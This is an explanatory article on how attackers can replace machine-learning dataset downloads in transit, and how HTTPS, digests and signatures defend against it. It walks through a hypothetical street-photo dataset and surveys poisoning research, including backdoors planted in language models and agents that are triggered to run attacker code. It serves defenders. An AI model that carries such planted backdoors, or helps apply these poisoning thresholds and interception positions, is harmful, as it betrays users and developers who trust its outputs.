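# Man-in-the-Middle Tampering with Dataset Downloads and SHA-256 Integrity Checks

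## How datasets are published, downloaded and poisoned

A machine-learning model learns from a dataset, a collection of examples such as labeled photographs. Most developers download a dataset that somebody else has published rather than gather the examples themselves. The files reach them through networks and servers that neither the publisher nor the developer runs. An attacker on that route, called a man-in-the-middle attacker, can read the files as they pass and replace them with altered ones. A model trained on the altered files may learn something the attacker chose.

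The standard defence against a replaced file uses SHA-256, a public function that turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The client (the person or program that downloads the dataset) computes the digest of the file that arrived and compares it with the digest the file should have. If someone has replaced the file, the two digests differ. The check takes little computation, but it helps only a client who knows the correct digest and makes the comparison.

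CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers reuse public datasets to save the work of collecting data, and that unnoticed changes to a small part of one can mislead every system trained on it. However, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, knew of no real attack of this kind on very large datasets collected from the web.

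### From publisher to training run

CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, is a small example of how a dataset gets from publisher to user. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky offers the Python version as one 163 MB compressed archive, which contains five training files and one test file of 10,000 images each, plus a file of class names. The archive is on a web server at the University of Toronto. A digest appears next to the download link, computed with MD5, an older function than SHA-256.

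Other organisations keep copies, called mirrors, which spread the load and keep the data available if the first server fails. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has one on its data portal, *CIFAR-10* (2024), with the same MD5 digest beside it. The portal gives the size as 170.5 MB, apparently because it counts a megabyte as a million bytes. A content delivery network (CDN) does similar work automatically. A company runs servers in many cities, and each holds temporary copies of popular files for nearby clients.

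Many users never visit the publisher's page, because a download tool fetches the archive for them. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.cifar* shows one such tool. When a user asks for CIFAR-10 with downloading switched on, the code looks for the six image files on the local disk and compares each with an MD5 digest written into the code. If all six match, it downloads nothing. Otherwise it fetches the archive from the Toronto address, passes along the archive's expected digest (the same one that Krizhevsky's page gives), and extracts the contents. It then checks the six files again and stops with an error if any is missing or different. If they all match, it loads the files and stacks the pictures into one array for training.

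The downloaded files stay on the disk as a cache, so the client does not have to download them again. One bad download can therefore supply the data for every later training run on the same machine. By the time training starts, the program is handling arrays of numbers that contain no record of which server they came from.

### Three forms of publication

The simplest way to publish a dataset is as a single archive, as with CIFAR-10. The publisher's own server or a mirror delivers the file, and the client may not detect which. For MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits split across several archives, Debian's *mnist.py*, an older version of the torchvision code, lists two addresses: researcher Yann LeCun's personal website, over an unencrypted connection, and Amazon storage, over an encrypted one. Debian's *download_mnist.py*, a script from PyTorch, lists the same two addresses.

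Larger datasets are often hosted on a hub, a website that stores many datasets and models as repositories of files. The best-known hub belongs to the company Hugging Face. Its repositories use Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of source code. Git handles files of many gigabytes poorly, so, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains, the repository keeps a small "pointer file" for each large file and the data sits in remote storage. In Git LFS, the older of the hub's two storage systems, a pointer file contains little more than a SHA-256 identifier and the file's size, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026).

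The publisher uploads the files, but other companies' machines deliver them. Hugging Face (2024) reported that it kept uploads in Amazon's storage service and served downloads through Amazon's CDN, which had more than 400 locations. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes a two-stage download under Xet, the newer system. The client first queries the hub, which returns an ordered list of the file's pieces and a short-lived signed web address for fetching them. The client then downloads the pieces from the CDN and joins them in order. The signature authorises the download but does not verify the content. The protocol also requires the client to reject a piece whose unpacked length is wrong, which catches a broken transfer but would not catch a substitute of equal length. Cryptographic hashes could catch such a substitute, and IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification of the protocol,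 identifies every piece and every file by a hash of its content.

The hub's client software keeps a cache too. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a folder where each large file is named by its SHA-256 digest. To find a file, the software works out which version the user wants and treats it as cached if an entry exists at the matching path. This lookup does not recompute the digest, whereas the CIFAR-10 code rereads and checks its local files each time.

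A URL-list dataset contains web addresses, each with a caption or label, but no images. Each client downloads the images from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues say datasets are published this way because of storage cost, privacy and copyright. For example, the non-profit group LAION lists 50 GB of addresses and captions for its LAION-400M dataset, compared with 10 TB of images. It keeps the images for internal use, so users must download their own. A common tool for this is img2dataset, which, according to its page on the Python package index PyPI, takes a list of addresses, downloads the images, resizes them and stores them in numbered folders. NVIDIA documents a similar pipeline that gets the list from Hugging Face and the images from the listed addresses.

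The content of a URL-list dataset comes from thousands or millions of unrelated website owners, most of whom have probably never heard of the dataset. Some of those sites change owners after the dataset is published, which makes split-view poisoning possible, where later clients receive different content from what the publisher indexed.

### Connections, digests and signatures

HTTP is the set of rules a client and a web server follow to request and return files. Plain HTTP sends everything unencrypted, so any machine that relays the traffic can read and change it. HTTPS encrypts the same exchange and lets the client detect changes made in transit.

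Encryption is little use if the machine at the far end is an impostor. The server therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and download tools trust to check that whoever asks for a certificate controls the domain. The check concerns control of a name. It does not cover the honesty of the owner or the contents of any file on the server. Carlini and colleagues ran into this from the other side. They bought expired domains that appeared in popular image datasets, to measure how often people still downloaded from them, and obtained valid certificates for every one. A client fetching a picture over HTTPS would have had a properly encrypted connection to the wrong people. (They sent back "not found" errors and poisoned nothing.)

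A hash function computes a fixed-length output, called a digest, from any sequence of bytes, regardless of the connection that delivered them. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long and usually written as 64 characters; the digest of "abc" begins ba7816bf. The same bytes always give the same digest. Changing one bit of a 40 GB archive produces a digest that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same digest. Computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker can compute one for a poisoned file as easily as a publisher can for the original.

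Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that the bytes are unchanged, from authenticity, which means that they come from the named publisher. Comparing a file with a digest shows only that the two match. If an attacker supplied both the file and the digest, the check succeeds even though the dataset is fake.

A digital signature lets the client check who published a dataset. The publisher signs with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must already have reason to trust. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) combine signatures with hashes, so the client verifies the creator's signature and then checks that the hashes match the contents. They name man-in-the-middle changes during transmission as one route for poisoning, and complain that training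 data is "widely replicated but weakly authenticated", with rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website. CIFAR-10's website, for example, provides only an MD5 hash.

### Poisoning, backdoors and accuracy tests

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers this kind usually detectable because it lowers ordinary measures of performance. A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, is harder to find because the model otherwise works normally.

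Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used poisoned MNIST data to plant a backdoor in a digit classifier. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, added the pixel to the copies, gave the copies a wrong label and trained a standard network on the mixture. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, such as a 1 labelled as a 5. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel. On ordinary images, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above a clean network's, and in some cases slightly lower.

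An accuracy test misses this for a simple reason. Suppose that a share *q* of the test images contains the trigger, and that the model is right on a share *a* of ordinary images and a share *b* of triggered ones. Then

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

The testers do not know the trigger, so their test set almost certainly contains no triggered images, which makes *q* zero and eliminates the term with *b*. The model can therefore get every triggered image wrong without lowering its test score.

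Backdoors do sometimes reduce accuracy on clean images. When Gu and colleagues moved on to American traffic signs, with a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone with class-by-class scores from a clean model might well have become suspicious. A group training on a dataset for the first time has no clean model to compare with, and it can't always rely on the test images either. CIFAR-10 packs its test file in the same archive as the training files, so whoever replaces the archive can also change the test images.

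The attacker in the 2017 experiments had more control than someone who tampers with a download, who can change only the files. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker also ran the training, and in some of the MNIST cases they had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. More recent work suggests that changing a small number of files can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times more data. Anthropic, a partner in the study, adds that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

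### A running example

In an invented but ordinary example, a research institute publishes 90,000 photographs of street scenes in three archive files, images-1.tar, images-2.tar and images-3.tar, each containing 30,000 photographs. A fourth file, labels.csv, has one line per photograph, giving its file name and class, such as bicycle, bus or stop sign. The institute describes the dataset on its website, which uses HTTPS. The archives are large, so a mirror at another university serves them, while the institute's own server provides the small label file.

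The client is a university group that wants to train an image classifier. A doctoral student runs a script that downloads the four files to the group's shared folder. The student extracts the archives, trains a model and gets respectable accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from the same download. Colleagues use the folder for the next two years.

The group has four files from two servers, and each needs its own check. A backdoor like the one in MNIST needs photographs with the trigger in an archive and false classes for them in labels.csv. NIST also describes clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged and typically need more poisoned examples. An attacker could carry out one of these by replacing only an archive. An attacker who replaced only labels.csv, by far the smallest file, could make the model classify stop signs as buses, and checking the three big archives would not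 reveal the change.

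## How files are replaced in transit

Encryption mainly determines what a man-in-the-middle attacker can see and change. Over unencrypted HTTP, the attacker sees the full web address of every file the client requests, usually the name of the requesting program, and the returned file. The attacker can change any of these or answer in the server's place.

On an HTTPS connection, the attacker can usually still see which server the client contacted and roughly how much data comes back. That may be enough to guess the file if the dataset is well known. For example, a transfer of about 170 MB from the University of Toronto's computer science server is quite likely CIFAR-10. But the attacker can only block or delay the transfer, because the client ends the connection if it detects a change.

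*BAD TRAFFIC* (2018), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, distinguishes a man-in-the-middle attacker from a weaker "man-on-the-side", who can add traffic to a connection but cannot block any. The weaker attacker's forged reply must reach the client before the genuine one, because the client accepts whichever arrives first. The genuine reply still arrives, so a recording of the traffic contains two different answers to one request. A man-in-the-middle attacker can avoid leaving this trace by blocking the genuine reply.

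### Positions on the route

The client's own network is the nearest place to attack. Whoever controls the router or Wi-Fi access point of an office, hotel or laboratory can alter the unencrypted traffic of everyone connected to it. An attacker with only a machine on the same network can sometimes do the same by making it impersonate the router. These attacks affect a household, a department or perhaps a campus, which is enough to target one research group.

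An attacker far from the client can redirect a download by falsifying answers from the Domain Name System (DNS). Before a client can contact a server, it has to look up the server's numerical address in DNS, usually through a DNS server that its internet provider or employer runs. A false answer can send the client to any machine. To falsify answers, the attacker needs control of the DNS server, a device that relays the queries, or the account through which the domain's owner manages its records. A hacked router affects only the clients behind it, while a hacked DNS server at an internet provider affects that provider's customers, and a changed record at the domain itself affects nearly everyone who uses the domain. Switching to another DNS server may not help, because ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted and a device on the route can answer them itself.

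Attackers can also divert traffic by announcing false routes. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can deliver to. Networks accept many of these announcements without verifying them, so an operator, or an intruder in an operator's network, can announce someone else's addresses and attract traffic meant for, say, a dataset mirror. Few people have the access needed to do this. The attack affects every client whose network accepts the false route, which could mean a region or much of the world, but it is also conspicuous because several organisations keep public records of route announcements.

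Customers' traffic already passes through their internet provider's machines, so the provider doesn't have to divert it. Many providers own equipment that inspects traffic to manage congestion or block websites, and some of that equipment can also insert replies. The provider's staff, a government that can compel them, or anyone who breaks in can misuse this equipment to target all of the provider's customers or a single one.

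Some organisations send their members' web traffic through an intercepting proxy, often to scan it for malware. To inspect HTTPS traffic, the organisation adds its own certificate authority to the computers it manages. The proxy can then present a certificate for any site, decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again. An administrator or intruder who controls the proxy can alter downloads for the whole organisation. If the proxy keeps copies of large files to save bandwidth, several groups may receive the same altered copy.

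Clients connect to mirrors and content delivery networks on purpose, but these still stand between publisher and client, so someone who controls one can serve altered files while the publisher's own copy stays intact. This requires administrative access to the mirror, to the publisher's account with the delivery company, or to the company's machines. A compromised mirror affects everyone who downloads from it. A compromised delivery account could affect every client worldwide, while a single compromised delivery server affects mostly the clients nearby.

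### A substitution in the running example

Suppose the doctoral student's script fetches the three archives from the mirror over plain HTTP, and labels.csv from the institute over HTTPS. An attacker has taken over the router in the student's department. The dataset is public, so the attacker has already downloaded it, altered a few hundred photographs in images-2.tar and repacked the archive.

When the script requests images-2.tar, the request passes through the router with the names of the mirror and the file in plain text. The attacker's software detects these names, blocks the request before it reaches the mirror, and replies with the usual success code, a file type, a length and the altered archive.

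The client compares the number of bytes it received with the number stated in the reply. This catches a connection that broke off halfway, but not a replaced file, because the attacker supplied both the file and the stated length. Comparing the file's size with the one on the institute's website wouldn't necessarily help either, since an attacker can add or remove harmless filler until the size matches.

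After that, the archive unpacks normally into 30,000 photographs with the expected names. The label file arrives intact, but it assigns classes to file names, not to the pictures themselves. If the attacker stored a marked photograph of a stop sign under a name that labels.csv lists as a bus, the photograph is now labeled a bus, although nobody has edited the label file. The script's log shows the mirror's correct address. A few hundred photographs out of 90,000 are too few to stand out when the student scrolls through the folder, and the trained model reaches the expected accuracy.

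### Tampering that researchers have caught

The documented cases concern software, and they show that attackers do use these positions. Citizen Lab found equipment on the network of Türk Telekom, a Turkish internet provider, that redirected hundreds of users in Turkey and Syria to spyware. They were trying to download ordinary Windows programs, including Avast Antivirus, Opera and 7-Zip, from the vendors' official websites. When a download request passed through, the equipment answered with a redirect, a routine instruction to fetch the file from another address, which the user's browser followed.

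The operators chose their targets by IP address, which was not always precise. In one case, more than a hundred people in Syria appeared to share a single Turkish address. Citizen Lab found the equipment by sending a request for the Opera browser to every IPv4 address. Dozens of Türk Telekom addresses returned the malicious redirect. The spyware files downloaded normally through a Turkish connection, but anyone who tried from abroad got an error message, so testing the link from another country would not have helped. Citizen Lab also bought a second-hand traffic-inspection device made by Sandvine and matched most of its behaviour to what it had seen in Turkey. Sandvine called the group's statements "false, misleading, and wrong".

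In November 2025, the security company ESET published *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks*, about a China-aligned espionage group it calls PlushDaemon. According to ESET, the group first takes over a router or similar device, probably through a software flaw or a weak default password. It then forwards the device's DNS queries to a malicious DNS server. If the name in a query belongs to a software update service, the server returns the address of the attackers' machine.

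ESET traced how attackers replaced an update to Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese. The program requested update instructions over HTTP, and the attackers' machine replied with instructions to download a file from what looked like Sogou's real address. The request for that file also went to the attackers, who sent malware. ESET reports that the attackers' malicious updates have reached victims in six places since 2019, including the United States, Taiwan and New Zealand. One victim was a university in Beijing.

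*Knife Cutting the Edge*, a February 2026 report by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes DKnife, a set of seven programs that runs on routers. Attackers had used it since at least 2019, and its control servers were still active in January 2026. The main program compares passing HTTP requests with a list of rules. If a rule matches and the file's name ends in, for example, .exe, .apk, .zip or .rar, the program forges a redirect to the attackers' file. The attacks Talos documents delivered malware through Windows programs and Android apps, but .zip and .rar archives can hold any kind of file, including photographs.

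Talos also found that each rule can set a minimum time between two injections against the same victim. Someone who becomes suspicious and immediately downloads the file again may therefore receive the genuine one.

### Whether HTTPS makes hash checks unnecessary

The attacks in Turkey and on Sogou's updates would have failed if every download had used HTTPS. Citizen Lab says the redirects were possible because the vendors' websites sent users to unencrypted downloads by default, even where they may have supported HTTPS. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Deliver Malware via ISP-Level DNS Poisoning* describes another case, investigated by the security firm Volexity, in which attackers broke into an internet provider and falsified its DNS answers. Volexity adds, in an account reposted by Malware News, that the attackers appeared to choose programs that fetched updates over insecure channels such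 as HTTP and did not properly check the installers' digital signatures.

When a download uses HTTPS, a hash check often adds very little protection against an attacker at a router, on a diverted route or at an internet provider. The attacker can send the client to the wrong machine, but that machine can't present a valid certificate for the right name, so the download stops with an error. In the running example, changing the script's links to HTTPS would have defeated the attacker in the department, provided that the mirror supports it. Where that change is possible, it is worth making before adding hash checks.

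The most common gap in this protection is a link that doesn't use HTTPS. A publisher's page can load over HTTPS and still contain plain HTTP links to the data, and the browser's padlock refers only to the page. Citizen Lab found that Download.com, a large software site, offered "secure download" links while apparently not supporting HTTPS. Some browsers now warn about HTTP downloads or block them, but a script generally won't. An HTTP link is risky even if the server redirects visitors to HTTPS, because an attacker can answer the first, unencrypted request.

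People also switch certificate checks off. Attacks and badly configured servers can produce the same certificate error, and bad configuration is far more common, so users learn to treat the check as an obstacle. When a certificate mismatch stopped a user of Amazon's machine-learning service from connecting to its storage, the answer in AWS re:Post's *SSLError SSL validation failed for https S3 endpoints invocations* listed ignoring the check as one of three options; the other two fixed the cause. *The ArcGIS Open Data site fails to download dataset* (2017), from the mapping company Esri, gave plain HTTP as the official workaround for a certificate fault that has since been repaired. On GitHub, a user with the same kind of trouble asked the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, to remove HTTPS from the download link for MNIST.

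A client that skips the certificate check still encrypts its traffic, but an attacker may have supplied the key. Talos reports that one of DKnife's programs presents its own certificate to mail software, decrypts the connection and extracts passwords. Mail software that checks certificates properly should reject that certificate, so the attack presumably depends on programs that don't check or users who click past the warning.

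Certificate authorities can issue a valid certificate to the wrong person. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's domain, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. An attacker who has diverted a server's traffic may not need to break into an authority. The authority usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by contacting the domain over the internet, and if that query is diverted too, the attacker can pass the check. The main browsers now expect certificates to appear in public logs, which makes such a certificate easier to discover, but most command-line download programs, which people tend to use for datasets, don't consult the logs.

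An organisation's proxy can intercept a connection without any mistake by an outside certificate authority, because the client's computer is configured to trust the proxy. The connection passes every check, and the student sees a normal HTTPS download.

Files can still be changed on the servers or between them, where the client's HTTPS connection doesn't protect them. HTTPS protects data only between the client and the machine where encryption ends, and for a large dataset that machine often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN). The CDN may have fetched its copy hours or weeks earlier, over a separate connection that the client can't inspect. If someone changed the file in storage or on its way to the CDN, HTTPS will deliver the changed file without an error. Hugging Face serves downloads through a CDN. There is no public sign that anyone has tampered with them, but the client can't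 confirm this without checking the content.

A client who has the publisher's digest can download a large archive from an unfamiliar mirror without trusting the mirror. HTTPS and digests complement each other, because the client often gets the digest over HTTPS.

### Datasets that clients still fetched over plain HTTP in 2026

Some well-known datasets were still exposed to tampering in transit in 2026. STL-10 is a Stanford University collection of 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs. As of August 2026, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.stl10* downloads the archive from a Stanford address over plain HTTP. It then checks the download against an MD5 digest stored in the code, so an ordinary substitution should fail. HTTPS seems to be available for this file, since galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.stl10* downloads an archive of the same name over HTTPS from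 another Stanford address.

COCO, a standard set of images of everyday scenes for training models to find objects, is a more worrying example. In June 2026 the code of todd, a small computer-vision library, still gave a plain HTTP address for COCO's server. DagsHub's *get coco*, an August 2025 copy of a script from Ultralytics, which makes object-detection software, uses the same server. It fetches the labels from GitHub over HTTPS, but downloads the 118,000 training images as one 19 GB archive over plain HTTP. The script follows any redirect it receives, unpacks the archive without checking it against a digest, and then deletes it, so nobody can check the original archive afterwards.

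The R version of torchvision downloads both of COCO's archives over plain HTTP, according to *dataset coco*. It checks the images against an MD5 digest, but it unpacks the archive of labels without using the digest listed for it. *dataset mnist* shows that in November 2025 the package also still downloaded Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, over plain HTTP, with an MD5 digest listed beside each address.

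Maintainers can fix this fairly easily. Version 0.21 of torchvision, preserved in Debian's *voc.py*, downloaded PASCAL VOC, another object-detection dataset, over plain HTTP. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.voc* now has an HTTPS address at the same university, Oxford. Both list the same MD5 digest for the 2012 archive, as expected if the server moved and the data didn't change. But a laboratory that never updated the older version will keep using the HTTP link.

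### Attacks that look similar

To the client, a download altered in transit can look the same as one from the publisher's hacked origin server. Ng (2026) reports in *How a compromised eScan update enabled multi-stage malware and blockchain C2* that in January 2026 customers of the antivirus program eScan received malicious updates through the vendor's legitimate update system. The attackers did not need to intercept any downloads. The difference matters for defence because an intruder on the publisher's server may be able to replace the published digest as well as the file.

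Even specialists can mistake a compromised server for interception on the network. When attackers sent some users of the text editor Notepad++ a malicious update in 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that they might be inside an internet provider's network, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*. Notepad++ (2026) instead attributed the attack to a compromise at the company that hosted its website, which let the attackers intercept and redirect update traffic. The case is hard to classify because the attackers controlled the publisher's server and used it to do what a man-in-the-middle attacker does.

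Someone who buys an expired domain from a dataset's list of addresses, as Carlini and colleagues did, can serve different files without intercepting any traffic. A malicious publisher does not need to intercept traffic either, because it poisons the dataset before release and every client receives the file it intended. HTTPS does not protect against either attack. If the publisher recorded a digest for each image, those digests can expose changed content at an expired domain, but a malicious publisher's digests will match its poisoned files.

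### Evidence of attacks on training datasets

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone altering a training dataset in transit. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of web-scale datasets. They studied attacks that use expired domains and edits to Wikipedia, and excluded interference with unencrypted traffic, which they said could only make their attacks more successful. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy, now that armed forces use AI to help choose targets.

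The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for datasets than it would be for software. Researchers noticed the attacks on software updates largely because the replaced files installed malware, which security products can detect and analysts can examine. A mislabelled photograph does nothing to the computer that stores it. If the group that downloaded the dataset kept no digest and deleted the archive after unpacking it, there may be little left to investigate. Even though DKnife delivered malware, about seven years passed between its earliest known use and Talos's report on it.

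On the other hand, such attacks might really be rare. The known groups wanted to spy on people, and malware does that far more directly than a poisoned image classifier. An attacker who does want to poison models has cheaper options than breaking into an internet provider. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. The advantage of tampering in transit is that an attacker can give one laboratory an altered archive while every other client receives the genuine one, so nobody else who uses the dataset would have anything to report.

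## What replaced files can do to a model or a computer

Tampering in transit is a hard way to poison a model, but it gives the attacker more control over the data than easier methods do. In the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied, the buyer of an expired domain controls some of a dataset's images but can't change the captions or the list of image addresses. Someone who replaces a whole archive can change every example in it, and the labels too if they are in the same file, as they are in each CIFAR-10 training file.

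The attacker can also remove examples. A classifier trained without photographs of bicycles at night will probably do badly on them. Missing photographs are hard to notice, especially if the attacker replaces them with other pictures so that the total stays the same. The attacker can make all these changes to the files sent to a single client.

The main difficulty for a man-in-the-middle attacker is timing, because they have to control the route while the download is happening. The owner of a domain can wait, since every later download will fetch the altered image. The student in the running example downloads the photographs only once, so an attacker who takes over the department's router a day late can't alter them in transit.

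The attacker may also know little about how the data will be used. The group training the model might shrink the photographs until a small trigger disappears, drop the class that the attacker cared about, or mix in several other datasets. Even if the backdoor works, the attacker can't use it without finding out where the model ends up, because somebody has to show the model the trigger.

### How little poison has been enough

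Poisoning a tiny share of the training data can change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, then used it to train an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. They tried to make the model assign one particular picture to a class they chose, and succeeded 60% of the time. When they tried instead to make a particular picture set off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

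They left the captions unchanged and replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. However, each attack affected only one chosen picture, so it was more limited than a backdoor that works on any image with the trigger. The training program also went through the data 32 times, so it used each poisoned image repeatedly.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Davies and Gal, with colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the training text for each included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful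 backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

One hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

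A follow-up a year later suggests the number depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run the attacker's code. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put each through clean post-training. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model or how the developer would train it.

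With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked after post-training in any of the five combinations of model and trigger tested. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main test. A strong effect required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents. At that level, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters.

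In those percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the 92.7% falls to 50.9%. The results for small amounts of poison come from single training runs and are erratic, with 50,000 documents doing slightly worse than 2,500. Still, 250 documents were not enough for this backdoor, though they were enough for the gibberish one.

Most research groups can't train a language model from scratch, so they are more likely to fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning two Llama models, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 10,000. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. But in 161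 fine-tuning runs, their backdoor, a hidden malicious action by an agent, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean data to poisoned data makes the backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

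They got a similar result with handwritten digits, which is closer to the running example. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network classified 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

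Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every 0 to 4 in the training set has both a patch and the label 7, the network has no basis for linking the label to the patch rather than the digit. Clean images of these digits would then make the patch the better explanation, because they show that the digits themselves are not sevens. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data does not have this effect by itself.

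Someone who checks a dataset by training a small model on a suspicious batch of files may find nothing wrong, and the backdoor may appear only once the client adds the rest of the data. An attacker who deletes clean examples to increase the share of poison could also end up with a weaker backdoor.

An attacker who just wants to make a model worse faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with varying shares of corruption and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed

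Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the corrupted share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the corrupted share therefore multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do. An attacker with this aim probably has to alter a lot of files, and the result is a visibly poor model.

### Changing only the labels

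An attacker may need to change only the labels in a dataset. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at junctions in Melbourne. Around 84% of the recordings were of cars and under 3% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. Trained on the altered labels, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

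Overall accuracy barely changes because trucks are rare. If a class makes up a share *β* of the test examples, misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by at most *β*. This failure would matter a great deal to a traffic authority that wants to keep trucks off a weak bridge, but the authority could easily miss it. Scores for each class would reveal the failure, but they would not reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger.

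The 0.5% figure makes the attack sound easier than it was. The training set had only about 182 truck recordings, so Dahme had relabelled 26% of them. Dahme acknowledges that the small class partly explains the result, and that a larger network might behave differently. The results at higher rates are hard to interpret because the 2% setting calls for 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The experiment shows that label changes can ruin a rare class, but the 48 relabelled recordings don't indicate how many an attack on another dataset would need.

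### The same amounts in the running example

The street dataset has 90,000 photographs, with 30,000 in each archive. The table shows how many photographs or labels the attacker would have to change if the shares from these experiments applied to this dataset.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Same share of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues: one picture misclassified | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | less than 1 |
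| Davies and Gal: gibberish, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of text | less than 1 |
| Hu and colleagues: running a command | about 500,000 documents | 0.1% of text | 90 |
| Dahme: trucks classified as cars | 48 labels | 0.5% | 450 |

The shares can't be applied from one study to another, since the result can be as little as a quarter of a photograph. The counts don't work as a general rule either. Half a million documents is more than five times the size of the street dataset. Documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is no sensible way to convert tokens into photographs. The models also had different things to learn, from a mistake about one picture to a command that had to survive several more stages of training.

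The digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which used 500 poisoned images, is probably the best guide for a simple visible trigger, so the attacker who altered a few hundred photographs in images-2.tar might succeed. But street scenes are much more varied than handwritten digits, and the kind of trigger matters too. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested several image triggers on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The triggers that worked poorly when 1% of the training examples were poisoned worked well at about 5%. In the street dataset, 1% is 900 photographs and 5% is 4,500. If all 4,500 were in images-2.tar, they would make up 15% of the archive, and the student might notice them while scrolling through it.

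For the label attack, the share of the class that is mislabeled matters more than the share of the dataset. Suppose 1,800 of the photographs show stop signs, with 600 in each archive. Dahme's 26% would be about 470 photographs, so a single archive contains enough. The attacker could mislabel them by swapping file names, as before, without editing labels.csv. Stop signs make up 2% of the photographs, so a model that got every one wrong would lose at most about two percentage points of accuracy.

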